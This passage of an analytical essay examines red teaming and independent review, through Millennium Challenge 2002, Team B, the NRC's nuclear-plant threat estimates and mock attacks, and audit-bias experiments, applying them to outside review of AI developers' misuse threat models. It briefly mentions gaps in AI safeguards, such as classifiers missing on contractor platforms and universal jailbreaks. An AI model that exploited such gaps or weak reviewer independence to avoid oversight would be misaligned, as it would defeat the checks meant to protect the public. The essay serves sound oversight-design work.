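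The organisers had a reasonable reply to part of this criticism. The exercise used real troops and ships as well as simulated ones, and ending it after an early defeat would have wasted most of the opportunity to learn. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog that collected the command's answers to Van Riper, argues that scripting is often necessary to test equipment and concepts, and that an exercise of this size could not have been free play, citing Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, the command's deputy commander. These arguments justify restoring the fleet, but they are a weaker defence of the later restrictions, which removed some of the resistance the new concepts were supposed to overcome.

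According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command conceded in its after-action review that it had constrained free play to deliver a blue victory. The Defense Science Board concluded that the exercise was more of a demonstration than an experiment. The Board had understood that the command would give the enemy force some freedom and would record when and why it restricted that freedom. Such a record would have shown which results came from the new concepts and which from the rules.

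After the exercise, the deputy commander said it had "validated" the three concepts under test. According to War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, this claim led Van Riper to go public, and the command never released an independent analysis. A constrained test can produce useful information, but it can't show that a concept would have survived the attacks the rules excluded.

Van Riper's report of 12 August 2002, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, points to another weakness. The exercise's key documents used a variety of terms for how the command would judge the concepts, and he settled on "assess" because it appeared in three of the six. It is much easier to announce afterwards that a concept has met the standard if nobody fixed it in advance. METR later had a similar concern about OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds. Van Riper called his evaluations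 subjective and said that his side could watch blue apply the three concepts but could not see the effect of various technical and procedural initiatives.

The Pentagon released part of the command's postmortem 22 years after the exercise. A researcher at the National Security Archive, a non-profit that obtains declassified documents, had requested it in 2013. The release took eleven years and reviews by five agencies, according to the Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

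The Board describes an older case that shows how much harm a constrained game can do. In May 1942, the Japanese navy held a four-day war game to test its plans for attacking Midway. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, overruled the umpires when their decisions hurt the Japanese side. Someone asked what the main carrier force would do if American carriers appeared on its flank, and the vague answer suggested that there was no plan. Many officers left the game dissatisfied but did not voice their doubts. American carriers did appear there during the battle, and Japan suffered a disastrous defeat.

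### Later guidance on reporting lines and staff

In May 2016 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issued Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, non-binding advice to commanders on using red teams. The Joint Chiefs wanted red teams to be independent of both planners and intelligence staff. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, they advised keeping red teams organisationally, physically and intellectually separate from intelligence staff, with separate chains of approval even when both groups study the same problem. The submarine programme had a strong relationship with the intelligence agencies but was not subordinate to them. The two approaches are compatible if intelligence analysts share information with a red team but cannot approve or block its findings.

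The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) takes the opposite approach. It replaced a 2013 guide about independent red teams and mainly teaches a "red team mindset", a set of quick techniques that planners can apply to their own work. The Ministry chose this approach because formal teams need time and people that many organisations lack. But it also lists the advantages of an external team, the first of which is that its members have no stake in the plan. Planners who check their own assumptions do not have that advantage. In its advice on devil's advocates, the Ministry also warns that planners who treat the exercise as a formality may trust a flawed plan more because it seems to have passed a test.

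Some of the handbook's techniques could be useful to an AI developer. In an assumptions review, a team marks the assumptions in a written plan, including unstated ones, which it can often spot from words such as "typically" and "generally". It then asks what evidence supports each assumption and what would happen if it were wrong. Such a review might not have exposed the missing classifiers at Anthropic, because the risk report left out the contractor platforms. Another technique, stakeholder mapping, starts with a list of everyone who could affect the plan or be affected by it. A thorough list of the people who could use Claude would have included the contractors.

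The guidance broadly agrees that a red team needs a powerful sponsor who will act on what it finds. Micah Zenko, whose 2015 book *Red Team* draws on interviews with people who did this work, also puts the boss's support first. Like the Defense Science Board, he wants a team that is independent of the organisation but understands how it works. The UK Ministry of Defence warns, however, that an unscrupulous sponsor may use a red team selectively for "hatchet jobs" on other people's plans.

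The sources also broadly agree that cleverness alone doesn't make someone a good red team member. The Board looks for imagination and the right temperament, while Zenko wants sceptics who are fearless but tactful. The Ministry recommends mixing subject experts with intelligent people who don't know the subject, and prefers a team of about six. Zenko and the Ministry both worry about how blue will receive criticism, though the Ministry adds that a red team must not avoid hard truths.

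The guidance differs more on how long a team should last. The Ministry would ideally form a new team for each project. The Board accepts both temporary and standing teams, but expects most members to serve for a limited time and then return to other work. Turnover makes capture less likely, because people leave before they grow too attached to the blue side. But the team also loses knowledge when they go, and the submarine programme probably benefited from decades of experience. A standing team with rotating members could keep some of both advantages.

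Rotation creates a career problem for red team members, because they often return to the people they have criticised. The Board gives the example of an engineer on a red team who has trouble challenging the Chief Engineer, for whom he used to work and will work again. Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* describes an imagined command whose red team reports to the chief of staff, who protects it. Three of the team's five members come from the operations, logistics and plans directorates. They bring useful knowledge but may have to criticise their own directorates' work.

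The Board protects such people mainly by recommending a sponsor who encourages dissent, while the Ministry asks for a "psychologically safe" environment. This is good advice, but it depends on the sponsor staying in the job and keeping their word. A firmer rule could guarantee members their next posting, or prevent anyone whose plan they reviewed from assessing their performance. Van Riper had retired in 1997, so he could criticise the exercise with less risk to his career than a serving officer.

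### What happened to the American teams

American forces expanded red teaming after the invasion of Iraq and later cut it back. Oren (2026) reports in *Maximize Your Returns* that the Army founded a red teaming school in 2004 but withdrew its funding in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other priorities. In September 2024, he found only 235 red team positions listed across the active Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. He also says that most red teams are now part of intelligence sections, despite the Joint Chiefs' advice to keep the two separate.

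Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, says that many commands kept the groups that imitate enemies but closed the standing teams that challenged the commands' own reasoning. *Don't box in the red team*, a 2012 article in the Armed Forces Journal, had warned that new doctrine would describe red teaming mainly as a way to understand the operating environment, and that independent teams would disappear as a result. The prediction was largely right about the outcome, but doctrine may not have been the cause, because the Joint Chiefs' 2016 advice strongly favoured independence.

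Gerber served on the red team at US Central Command in 2012 and 2013. In its 2013 plans, the command assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international mission ended, and that the Syrian government would soon collapse. Her team challenged both assumptions. The Afghan government fell in 2021, and Bashar al-Assad stayed in power in Syria until December 2024.

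The planners acknowledged the team's alternatives but struggled to put them into formal plans. They had no clear process for writing a new contingency plan without an order, and nobody required them to show the alternatives to decision makers. The team had access, enough independence to disagree, and doubts that proved justified, but it had little effect. Gerber chose these examples herself and doesn't say how often her team was wrong. Still, they show why a reporting line is not enough if the person receiving the reports doesn't have to respond.

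As a remedy, she proposes presenting red team findings to commanders and requiring planners to write down why they reject any of them. OpenAI did something close to this when it explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations about gpt-oss. A written reason lets others judge whether the rejection was sensible, and makes it harder to ignore a finding because it is inconvenient.

### Experience instead of measurement

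This guidance is based on experience rather than measurement. The Defense Science Board relied on its members' service, accounts from people who ran or used red teams, and historical cases. One of its government advisers came from Joint Forces Command, whose exercise the Board criticised, and another came from the Pentagon office that had set up one of the teams the Board reviewed. People like these know a great deal about red teams, but may also have reasons to think well of them.

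The historical cases have a different problem, because the Board knew how each one had ended. It is much easier to find failures to challenge a plan that led to defeat than to find plans that succeeded unchallenged. The Board also lists the principles behind the submarine programme without looking for programmes that followed them and failed. The missile defence teams come closest to a comparison of different levels of access, but they had different tasks, and nobody seems to have counted the faults each team found.

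The Air Force's red team judged its success more concretely, by whether its data changed a development plan or a purchase, for example by limiting initial production so that a later version could be better. This is more informative than counting recommendations, although a team could change a plan for the worse. Gerber wants the Pentagon to study which kinds of red team work best under which conditions. This suggests that the basic questions were still open 23 years after the Board's review.

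### Leaks and publication

The Defense Science Board counted leaking as a failure because a red team depends on the trust of the blue team, whose plan it tests. Engineers are less likely to admit a weakness to someone who may leak it to the press. In a memo drafted for the Secretary of Defense, the Board wrote that "red teams are not an oversight function". Their findings were for the people who could improve the plan.

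Outside AI reviewers also want to improve developers' plans, but they write for the public too. METR, for example, publishes its reviews partly so that people can judge a company's claims. In the submarine programme, a secret report could reach an official outside the programme who could order a correction. At an AI company, the most senior reader of a private review may be the chief executive who wants to release the model, and if the company ignores the review, perhaps nobody outside will know.

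Publication also has drawbacks. A detailed account of a weakness can help attackers, and staff may say less to a reviewer who can quote them. Anthropic gave METR private information that changed some of METR's judgements, and it might have shared less without some control over the published text. An outside evaluator embedded in a company would face this problem every day and would be at greater risk of capture.

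Publishing on agreed terms is different from leaking, because the developer knows the terms before it shares anything. A reviewer who keeps to them has not betrayed anyone's trust. The choice is hard when the terms let the developer veto publication and the reviewer finds something serious. Keeping the agreement would leave the public uninformed, but breaking it could lead every company to deny access to this reviewer and others.

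Van Riper damaged confidence in an official exercise by going to the press, but if he had stayed silent, the public might have known little beyond the claim that the new concepts had been validated. The Board itself drew on his concerns when it criticised the exercise. The Board's rule against leaks is reasonable where someone with authority over the blue team will act on a private report. Most reviewers of AI threat models have no such person to report to, so they have more reason to insist, before they start, on the right to publish.

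## Two official threat estimates and the outsiders who changed them

In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, study its secret data on Soviet nuclear forces and write a rival to the official estimate. Team B concluded that government analysts had underestimated Soviet ambitions. In 2003 outsiders pushed a different threat estimate down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was deciding how strong an attack nuclear power plants must be able to repel, and after the industry objected, NRC staff dropped several weapons from the list of those attackers might use.

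### How Team B came about

American intelligence agencies set out their joint judgements in National Intelligence Estimates. By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers that included the physicist Edward Teller, believed these estimates understated the growth of Soviet strategic weapons. Its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford that August. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, replied that the advisers should first examine an estimate already in progress. They did, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

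Team B consisted of three panels. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a critical account, they studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the effect of Soviet air defences on American bombers, and Soviet strategic objectives. The president's advisers helped choose the members of all three. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on objectives and did some of the recruiting. At its first meeting, he hoped to bring in Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). The final report by Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues lists Nitze among the panel's advisers.

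The panel's instructions also favoured one answer. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints the panel's mandate to determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than officially estimated. People can often make a good case for something false, so a "yes" would not show that the Soviets had such aims.

The panel answered yes, arguing that the Soviet Union intended to surpass the United States in strategic arms and was building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. In the panel's view, American analysts had missed this because they judged Soviet forces by an American idea, mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because each could destroy the other in return. Under that idea, a country gains little from more missiles once it can retaliate, though it has reasons to keep building them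 if it plans to win a war.

### How far the estimate moved

Pipes's panel finished its report on 1 December 1976, and the official estimate followed on 21 December, according to *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism*. Five days later, the *New York Times* published a claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". In January, Gil wrote in *A New Academic Debate* that press reports said the CIA used to think the Soviets wanted parity and now thought they wanted superiority.

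The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the 180-degree claim incorrect. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican member who defended Team B, described a much more gradual shift. By his account, analysts had first predicted that the Soviets would not build as many missiles as the United States, then that they would not build substantially more, and then that they would not seek the ability to win a nuclear war. The analysts' latest view was that the Soviets might be seeking that ability but could not be sure it would work. Wallop complained that the analysts still measured both sides' forces by mutual assured destruction, so they had not accepted Team B's main criticism.

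Nobody can say how much of the change was due to Team B. The agencies had started work on the 1976 estimate before the panels existed, and the Soviet buildup was itself a reason for analysts to change their minds. A sealed draft from before the first meeting with Team B would have helped separate Team B's influence from that of the buildup.

The panels on missiles and air defences did better. The committee found real give-and-take between them and the agencies' analysts, and thought the panels contributed constructively. The president's advisers and the Director of Central Intelligence had agreed that the objectives panel would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort attacking much older estimates. The agencies made matters worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents.

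The subject matter probably explains part of the difference. Two experts who disagree about a missile's accuracy can examine the same test flights, but no similar test shows what a government wants. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes Paul Warnke, an arms control official, who thought it should have been obvious that an "independent" analysis of objectives could not produce useful results. This seems too strong, since outsiders can still notice that analysts have assumed their opponent thinks as they do. Even so, the committee credited the objectives panel mainly with useful points on technical questions.

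### Choosing challengers for their views

The committee mainly objected that the objectives panel represented only one part of the range of expert opinion, which "predetermined" the result. Gary Hart, a Democratic member, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that agencies could already dissent from an estimate, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA or the State Department did. Wallop replied that, until recently, dissenters could state their views only in small footnotes.

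Daniel Patrick Moynihan, another Democrat on the committee, defended the selection. He thought it reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the earlier estimates, because the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. He compared the review to a hypothetical one in 1962 by experts who had doubted the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that the Soviets were far ahead in missiles. This is a good argument if the earlier estimates were misleading, but that was one of the points in dispute.

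An example with invented numbers shows how much the selection of panel members matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Soviet aims are more ambitious than officially estimated. A panel with mixed views would report that they are more ambitious 80% of the time if true and 30% if false, so its report should raise the reader's confidence to about 73%. A panel of committed pessimists might report the same thing 95% of the time if true and 80% if false, so its report should raise the reader's confidence only to about 54%, even if every member is honest. Likewise, a finding that misuse risk is low is weaker evidence when an AI company has chosen reviewers who usually find it low.

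The calculation applies only to the panel's verdict. A pessimist can still find a real mistake, which others can check regardless of who found it. Wallop wanted separate teams of analysts, each making its best case from the evidence. That could work well, but in 1976 nobody appointed a panel to argue that Soviet aims were more modest than the estimate suggested. Instead of separate teams, the committee recommended more closely supervised outside reviews by broadly representative groups.

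### Whether Team B was right

The committee declined to judge whose estimate was correct. Wallop reasonably objected that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy. Moynihan proposed looking at how well each side had predicted and explained events, and by early 1978 he thought the official estimates had mostly failed. He also said that Team B's view had gone "from heresy to respectability" in about a year. That change is weaker evidence of the view's accuracy, because the panel's conclusions had leaked. The historian Anne Cahn, also quoted by Militarist Monitor, wrote that officials in the new Carter administration paid little attention to the reports, but that the conclusions of Pipes's panel had been "publicly and repeatedly aired".

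Some of the panel's specific claims were inaccurate or poorly reasoned. It thought the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice as many as they actually had. It also suggested that the Soviets might have deployed a system for detecting submarines without using sound, even though it had found no evidence of a working one, and this way of reasoning can never show that a threat is absent.

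A later defender quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B* admits that the team made mistakes but says Russian sources have shown it was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". The defender and the critics could both be partly right. Soviet officers may have planned to win a nuclear war while their factories built fewer bombers than the team expected. But most armies plan to win any war they might fight, so such plans don't show that Soviet leaders wanted a nuclear war or expected to survive it.

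### The Rumsfeld Commission

The 1998 Rumsfeld Commission, which studied the threat from ballistic missiles, could more fairly be called balanced. In 1995 the intelligence agencies had judged that no country other than the established nuclear powers would build a missile able to reach the mainland United States within 15 years. The commission concluded that North Korea or Iran could build one within about five years of deciding to. According to the Defense Science Board, the commission examined the same data as the agencies but identified other paths an adversary might take.

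Defenders could point out that the commission was unanimous even though one member, the physicist Richard Garwin, was sceptical of missile defence. North Korea also launched a three-stage rocket over Japan within weeks of the report. Critics objected that the commission had described what a country could do, while the agencies had tried to predict what it was likely to do. Switching from what is likely to what is possible can make a threat seem closer without any new evidence.

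North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, 19 years after the report. This doesn't prove the commission wrong, because its five-year estimate ran from a decision whose date outsiders don't know. The Defense Science Board's favourable description doesn't settle whether the commission was right, because the Board was advising Rumsfeld, who had become Secretary of Defense, and its chairman, William Schneider, had served on the commission.

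### The attack a nuclear plant must repel

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes a threat model called the "design basis threat." It describes the attack that a nuclear power plant's guards must be able to defend against, including the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The plants pay for the defenses needed to meet it. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC decided to revise it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reconstructed how the revision happened in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006).

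The NRC's threat assessment staff began with intelligence on terrorists around the world. For each weapon or tactic, they asked who had used it, where, how often and against what kind of target, and how easily others could get it. In January 2003 they sent a draft to the industry, state governments and other federal agencies. They collected comments while still analysing the intelligence, and gave their final proposal to the NRC's commissioners in April.

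The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobby group, objected to three parts of the draft.

| Part of the threat | NEI's objection | Staff's final proposal | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely at that size, and some sites had too little land for barriers | Reduced to the size NEI had proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Too expensive to defend against, or typical of an "enemy of the United States" | Several removed | Two more removed |
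| Violent insider | No affordable defence, and plants already vetted staff more strictly | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by monitoring staff |

The "enemy of the United States" objection came from a 1967 NRC rule that exempts plants from defending against such an enemy. According to NRC officials, the rule was meant to cover a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

NEI estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. For the country's 65 sites, that is $65 million to $455 million at first, plus up to $130 million a year. The industry said it had spent over $1.2 billion on security since September 2001. Costs this large gave NEI a strong reason to argue that terrorists would not use the weapon.

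NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and from considering what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO concluded that the process "created the appearance" that the NRC had made changes to suit the industry, though it did not claim to have disproved the officials' account. It also noted that the intelligence had not changed when the staff adopted the changes. Longer analysis of the same intelligence could have led the staff to a better conclusion, but they were hearing the industry's objections at the same time and might not have known themselves which had persuaded them.

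In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, the director of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, described GAO's report as detailing the industry's "inappropriate influence". GAO had raised the possibility of such influence but had not said that it happened.

### What the regulator replied

GAO recommended that a different NRC office collect the industry's comments, so that the people assessing terrorists would not also be negotiating with the plants. It also wanted the commissioners to write down how they decide what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to face. The commissioners had removed one weapon that the staff reported had turned up in arms caches inside the United States, and another that appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The memo recording the decision included no reason for either removal.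 One commissioner thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that their use had become more likely but wanted the staff to study whether private guards could defend against them.

In its reply, the NRC (2006) denied that the commissioners had acted arbitrarily. It argued that detailed criteria could restrict their judgement too much and that their voting records explained their reasons well enough. It said it had consulted the industry during the analysis to improve security quickly after September 2001, and had since returned to finishing its proposals before asking for comments.

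The need for speed is a fair excuse for 2003. Returning to the old order was also an improvement, but GAO pointed out that threat assessment never really stops, so the same staff would still deal with the industry while working on the next revision. The NRC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. GAO later marked at least one of them as implemented, citing a March 2007 rule that added cyberattacks and waterborne bombs to the public version of the threat estimate.

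### The guard company that supplied the attackers

The NRC tests plants with mock assaults by a team that uses the weapons and tactics in the design basis threat. By 1998 it had tested 57 plants, and the attackers had reached their goal at 27 of them (47%). These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026), a critical article by a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists. The NRC cancelled the programme in the summer of 1998 after pressure from the industry. David Orrik, who led the tests, filed a formal dissent, which managers rejected. He and other dissenters then leaked their concerns to the press, and the NRC restored the programme. The Defense Science Board regarded leaks as a way for red teams to fail, but this leak saved the programme.

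When the NRC redesigned the tests in 2003, it found that the attackers were often not skilled enough. Before 2001, they had been police officers or guards from the plant being tested or other plants, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). Lyman remembers the NRC itself providing the attackers, but the Inspector General's account is more detailed.

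NRC staff gave the commissioners five options and recommended that the industry select and train a single pool of attackers. The staff left out a written offer from the Department of Energy, which tests security at its own nuclear sites. The NRC Office of the Inspector General judged the offer workable and thought the commissioners should have seen it. A manager said he had told the commissioners in a briefing that the Department could supply attackers, but the chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing of a proposal. The commissioners chose the industry's pool.

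In June 2004 NEI gave the contract to Wackenhut, a company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The manager who had developed the options had imagined guards on loan from across the industry, and had never considered that NEI might hire a security firm. Several of his colleagues had avoided learning about the bids so that they would not influence the award. As a result, nobody at the NRC objected to the conflict of interest before NEI signed.

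POGO called the arrangement a "blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut's attackers could go easy on plants the company guarded, or attack its competitors' plants harder. CorpWatch's *US: Conflict of interest may hurt nuke security* reports that the company's guards had also cheated before a mock attack at a government nuclear site. The NRC replied that a company familiar with the plants would make a "more worthy and knowledgeable adversary". This is the usual tradeoff between access and independence, and the NRC had a point. A commissioner added that the old system, in which a plant's own guards could play the attackers, had a worse conflict of interest.

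NEI and Wackenhut agreed to three safeguards:

- The manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, not to the head of its nuclear guard business.
- The team would include guards from other companies, who came to make up about a third of it.
- No one would take part in an attack on their home plant.

The NRC could check the last two promises against the team's roster. It looked at Wackenhut's organisation chart and met the chief executive, but could not really verify whom the manager answered to in practice. All three promises were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. In March 2006 the manager moved to another job inside Wackenhut, taking his knowledge of the tests with him.

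The NRC's own controls were probably more important. Its inspectors chose the targets, approved the attack plans and decided the results, while its contractors followed the attackers through each exercise. The Inspector General watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that anyone had leaked a scenario, but could not rule out that the two sides of Wackenhut had exchanged information. The Inspector General also found that the NRC had handed out test schedules much earlier than necessary.

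GAO watched three inspections at two sites. At one site, some or all of the mock attackers got into the protected area in each of three exercises, and the owner then spent $37 million on improvements. The attackers were therefore capable of exposing weaknesses in a plant's security, though GAO did not say who guarded this one. Elsewhere, an employee made gestures during a safety check that may have shown guards which targets would be attacked that evening.

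Comparing results at Wackenhut's plants with results at the others would reveal only extreme favouritism, because so few plants fail. Lyman reports that about 5% to 10% of plants have failed each year under the newer tests. With roughly 32 sites in each group, that would mean only two or three failures per group in a three-year cycle. The fall in the failure rate from 47% is also hard to interpret. Plants probably did improve, since they spent heavily on security and had to face a stronger threat, but a less determined attacking team would also lower the rate.

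Since 2005, federal law has required a test at each plant every three years (Congressional Research Service, 2006). According to Lyman, the commissioners decided in April 2026 that by 2028 the NRC will only observe exercises that the plants run themselves. He says the NRC's staff had not offered this option and that it resembles an industry proposal from before 2001. If he is right, the plants will gain control over much of what made the Wackenhut arrangement tolerable.

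### How to recognise a mistake

Neither a higher estimate nor a lower one is a mistake in itself. Team B's claims about bombers could be compared with later counts, but there is much less to compare the NRC's decisions with. If there were a 1% chance each year that terrorists would attack an American plant with one of the weapons the NRC removed, there would still be about a 79% chance of no such attack in the 23 years from 2003 to 2026. A long period without such an attack is therefore weak evidence that the NRC was right.

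The Department of Energy offers the best available comparison, because it wrote its own threat estimate for similar sites from similar intelligence. GAO reports that the two agencies analysed vehicle bombs in much the same way, and that most bombs terrorists had used were smaller than the one in the NRC's final version. NEI may well have been right about the bomb, even though it had a financial reason to say so. The Department included several weapons that the NRC had left out, so the industry's success on weapons looks less justified. The Department could have been too cautious, but it was not weighing a plant owners' lobby's comments on the NRC's draft when it chose its own list.

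The NRC also used one document to describe both what terrorists might do and what private guards should have to stop. A regulator can reasonably decide that stopping some attacks is the government's job, as the commissioners did with attacks from the air, but it should keep those attacks in the threat assessment and name whoever is responsible for stopping them. An AI developer that cannot protect its models from the most capable state hackers could likewise keep those hackers in its threat model and name who is responsible for stopping them. If it removes them because defending against them costs too much, a reviewer who reads only the final version may conclude that they are not a threat.

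## Experiments on who pays the reviewer, and the new AI audit laws

When a company that guarded nuclear plants also supplied the mock attackers, nobody could measure whether this made the tests easier, because that would have required running the same tests with attackers who had no connection to the plants. Two experiments published in 2013 made this kind of comparison, one with pollution auditors in India and the other with psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders for American courts.

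### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. To limit conflicts of interest, the state required audit firms to meet technical standards, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certification for inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

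Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, they left 240 plants under the usual system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

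- Selection. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Payment. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
- Checking. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Bonus. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

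The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the usual system to check the ordinary auditors' work. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for particulates, the solid matter in smoke, while the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits, and the auditors had passed another 29% that the colleges found above them. If the auditors also passed every reading that was within the limits, about a third of their passes were false.

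The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 5% of all readings. By the same calculation, about 8% of the readings that auditors reported as compliant were now false. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on attracting better auditors. But auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit (39%, compared with 14% for the colleges).

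The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished plants. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it usually threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity. Honest audits changed the plants' behaviour at least partly because the regulator could and would act on bad results.

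### Why the experiment does not isolate payment

Duflo and colleagues made the four changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected some of the changes to fail without the others. A flat fee from a central pool does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, and an assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the results.

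The experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but it can't isolate the effect of changing who pays. The new fee was also nearly twice the old average, so the payment reform itself changed both who paid and how much.

The evidence about two of the changes is weaker. Reported pollution rose sharply under the new system at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but not under the usual system. Duflo and colleagues think the bonus made auditors more accurate, though they had not randomised its timing. Audit firms also became more accurate at plants under the usual system if the colleges had recently checked their work there. Auditors seem to have been more careful when they expected someone to check their readings, even if the plant was paying them.

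Gujarat's regulator approved a similar reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which had supported the research. The regulator adopted random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, but 3ie doesn't mention the accuracy bonus. J-PAL reports that software now makes the assignments, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence them. Plants pay the fixed fee and cannot choose their auditor.

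### Bias without intent

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known they were inventing results. Reviewers can also favour a client without realising it, as Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) found in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* The researchers hired 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists and gave them identical files to assess. They deceived the experts about the client, so that some thought the prosecution had hired them and the rest thought the defence had. The files were genuine records from four cases involving sexually violent offenders, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. The experts scored each offender with two standard risk assessment tools.

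Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution group would then score an offender higher than one from the defence group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

In real trials, lawyers can pick experts who already tend to favor their side. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that most earlier studies used data from actual cases and so could not explain why experts were partial. In the experiment, the researchers chose which side each expert believed they were working for, so lawyers' choices can't explain the result.

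The bias was smaller on the Static-99R, a structured tool, than on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist that relies more on the expert's personal judgement, according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training*. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, a later study of the same bias, suggests that experts may come to feel part of a team, or unconsciously give more weight to evidence that helps their side. Murrie said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that nobody thinks they're "the hired gun".

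Both groups received money, so the difference came from whom they thought they were helping. Banning auditor fees that depend on the result would not remove this kind of bias, and unpaid reviewers could have it too. The bias may be weaker when the client asks for criticism, as AI companies that hire reviewers usually do, than in a court case with two openly opposed sides. The experiment did not test this.

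### What applies to misuse threat models

A second team can re-measure some claims in a threat model, as it could pollution readings. Examples are the share of traffic that reaches the classifiers and the share of harmful requests they block. If an AI auditor misreported five test results and a second team repeated a random fifth of all the auditor's tests, the second team would have about a 67% chance of repeating at least one of the five. But it would need the same version of the model and the same access, and the company may have changed its classifiers by then.

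Other claims are closer to the PCL-R, such as the claim that few groups will attempt an attack, or that a model's scientific ideas are not original enough to matter. Anthropic's CB-2 rating depended heavily on judgements like these. Nobody can check within a couple of weeks whether a forecast of a rare attack was right, and even decades without an attack may not settle it. A regulator could pay a bonus for accurate short-term predictions, such as how soon someone will publish a universal jailbreak, but an auditor could do well on those and still be wrong about the attackers.

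A regulator could measure whether the client affects reviewers' judgement by giving the same threat model to many reviewers and randomly assigning some to work for the developer and the rest for a public body. It would need about 45 reviewers, a lot in this field, to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias as large as the largest one Murrie and colleagues found. Detecting a smaller bias would require more. An easier precaution, suggested by the smaller effect on the Static-99R, is to make reviewers answer specific questions about each assumption before they give an overall rating.

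Neither experiment varied access. The pollution auditors could measure emissions at the chimney, and all the forensic experts had the same files. A randomly assigned auditor with no financial ties could still have failed to notice that Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked classifiers if the company had not disclosed the platforms or given access to its usage records.

### Rules for AI auditors

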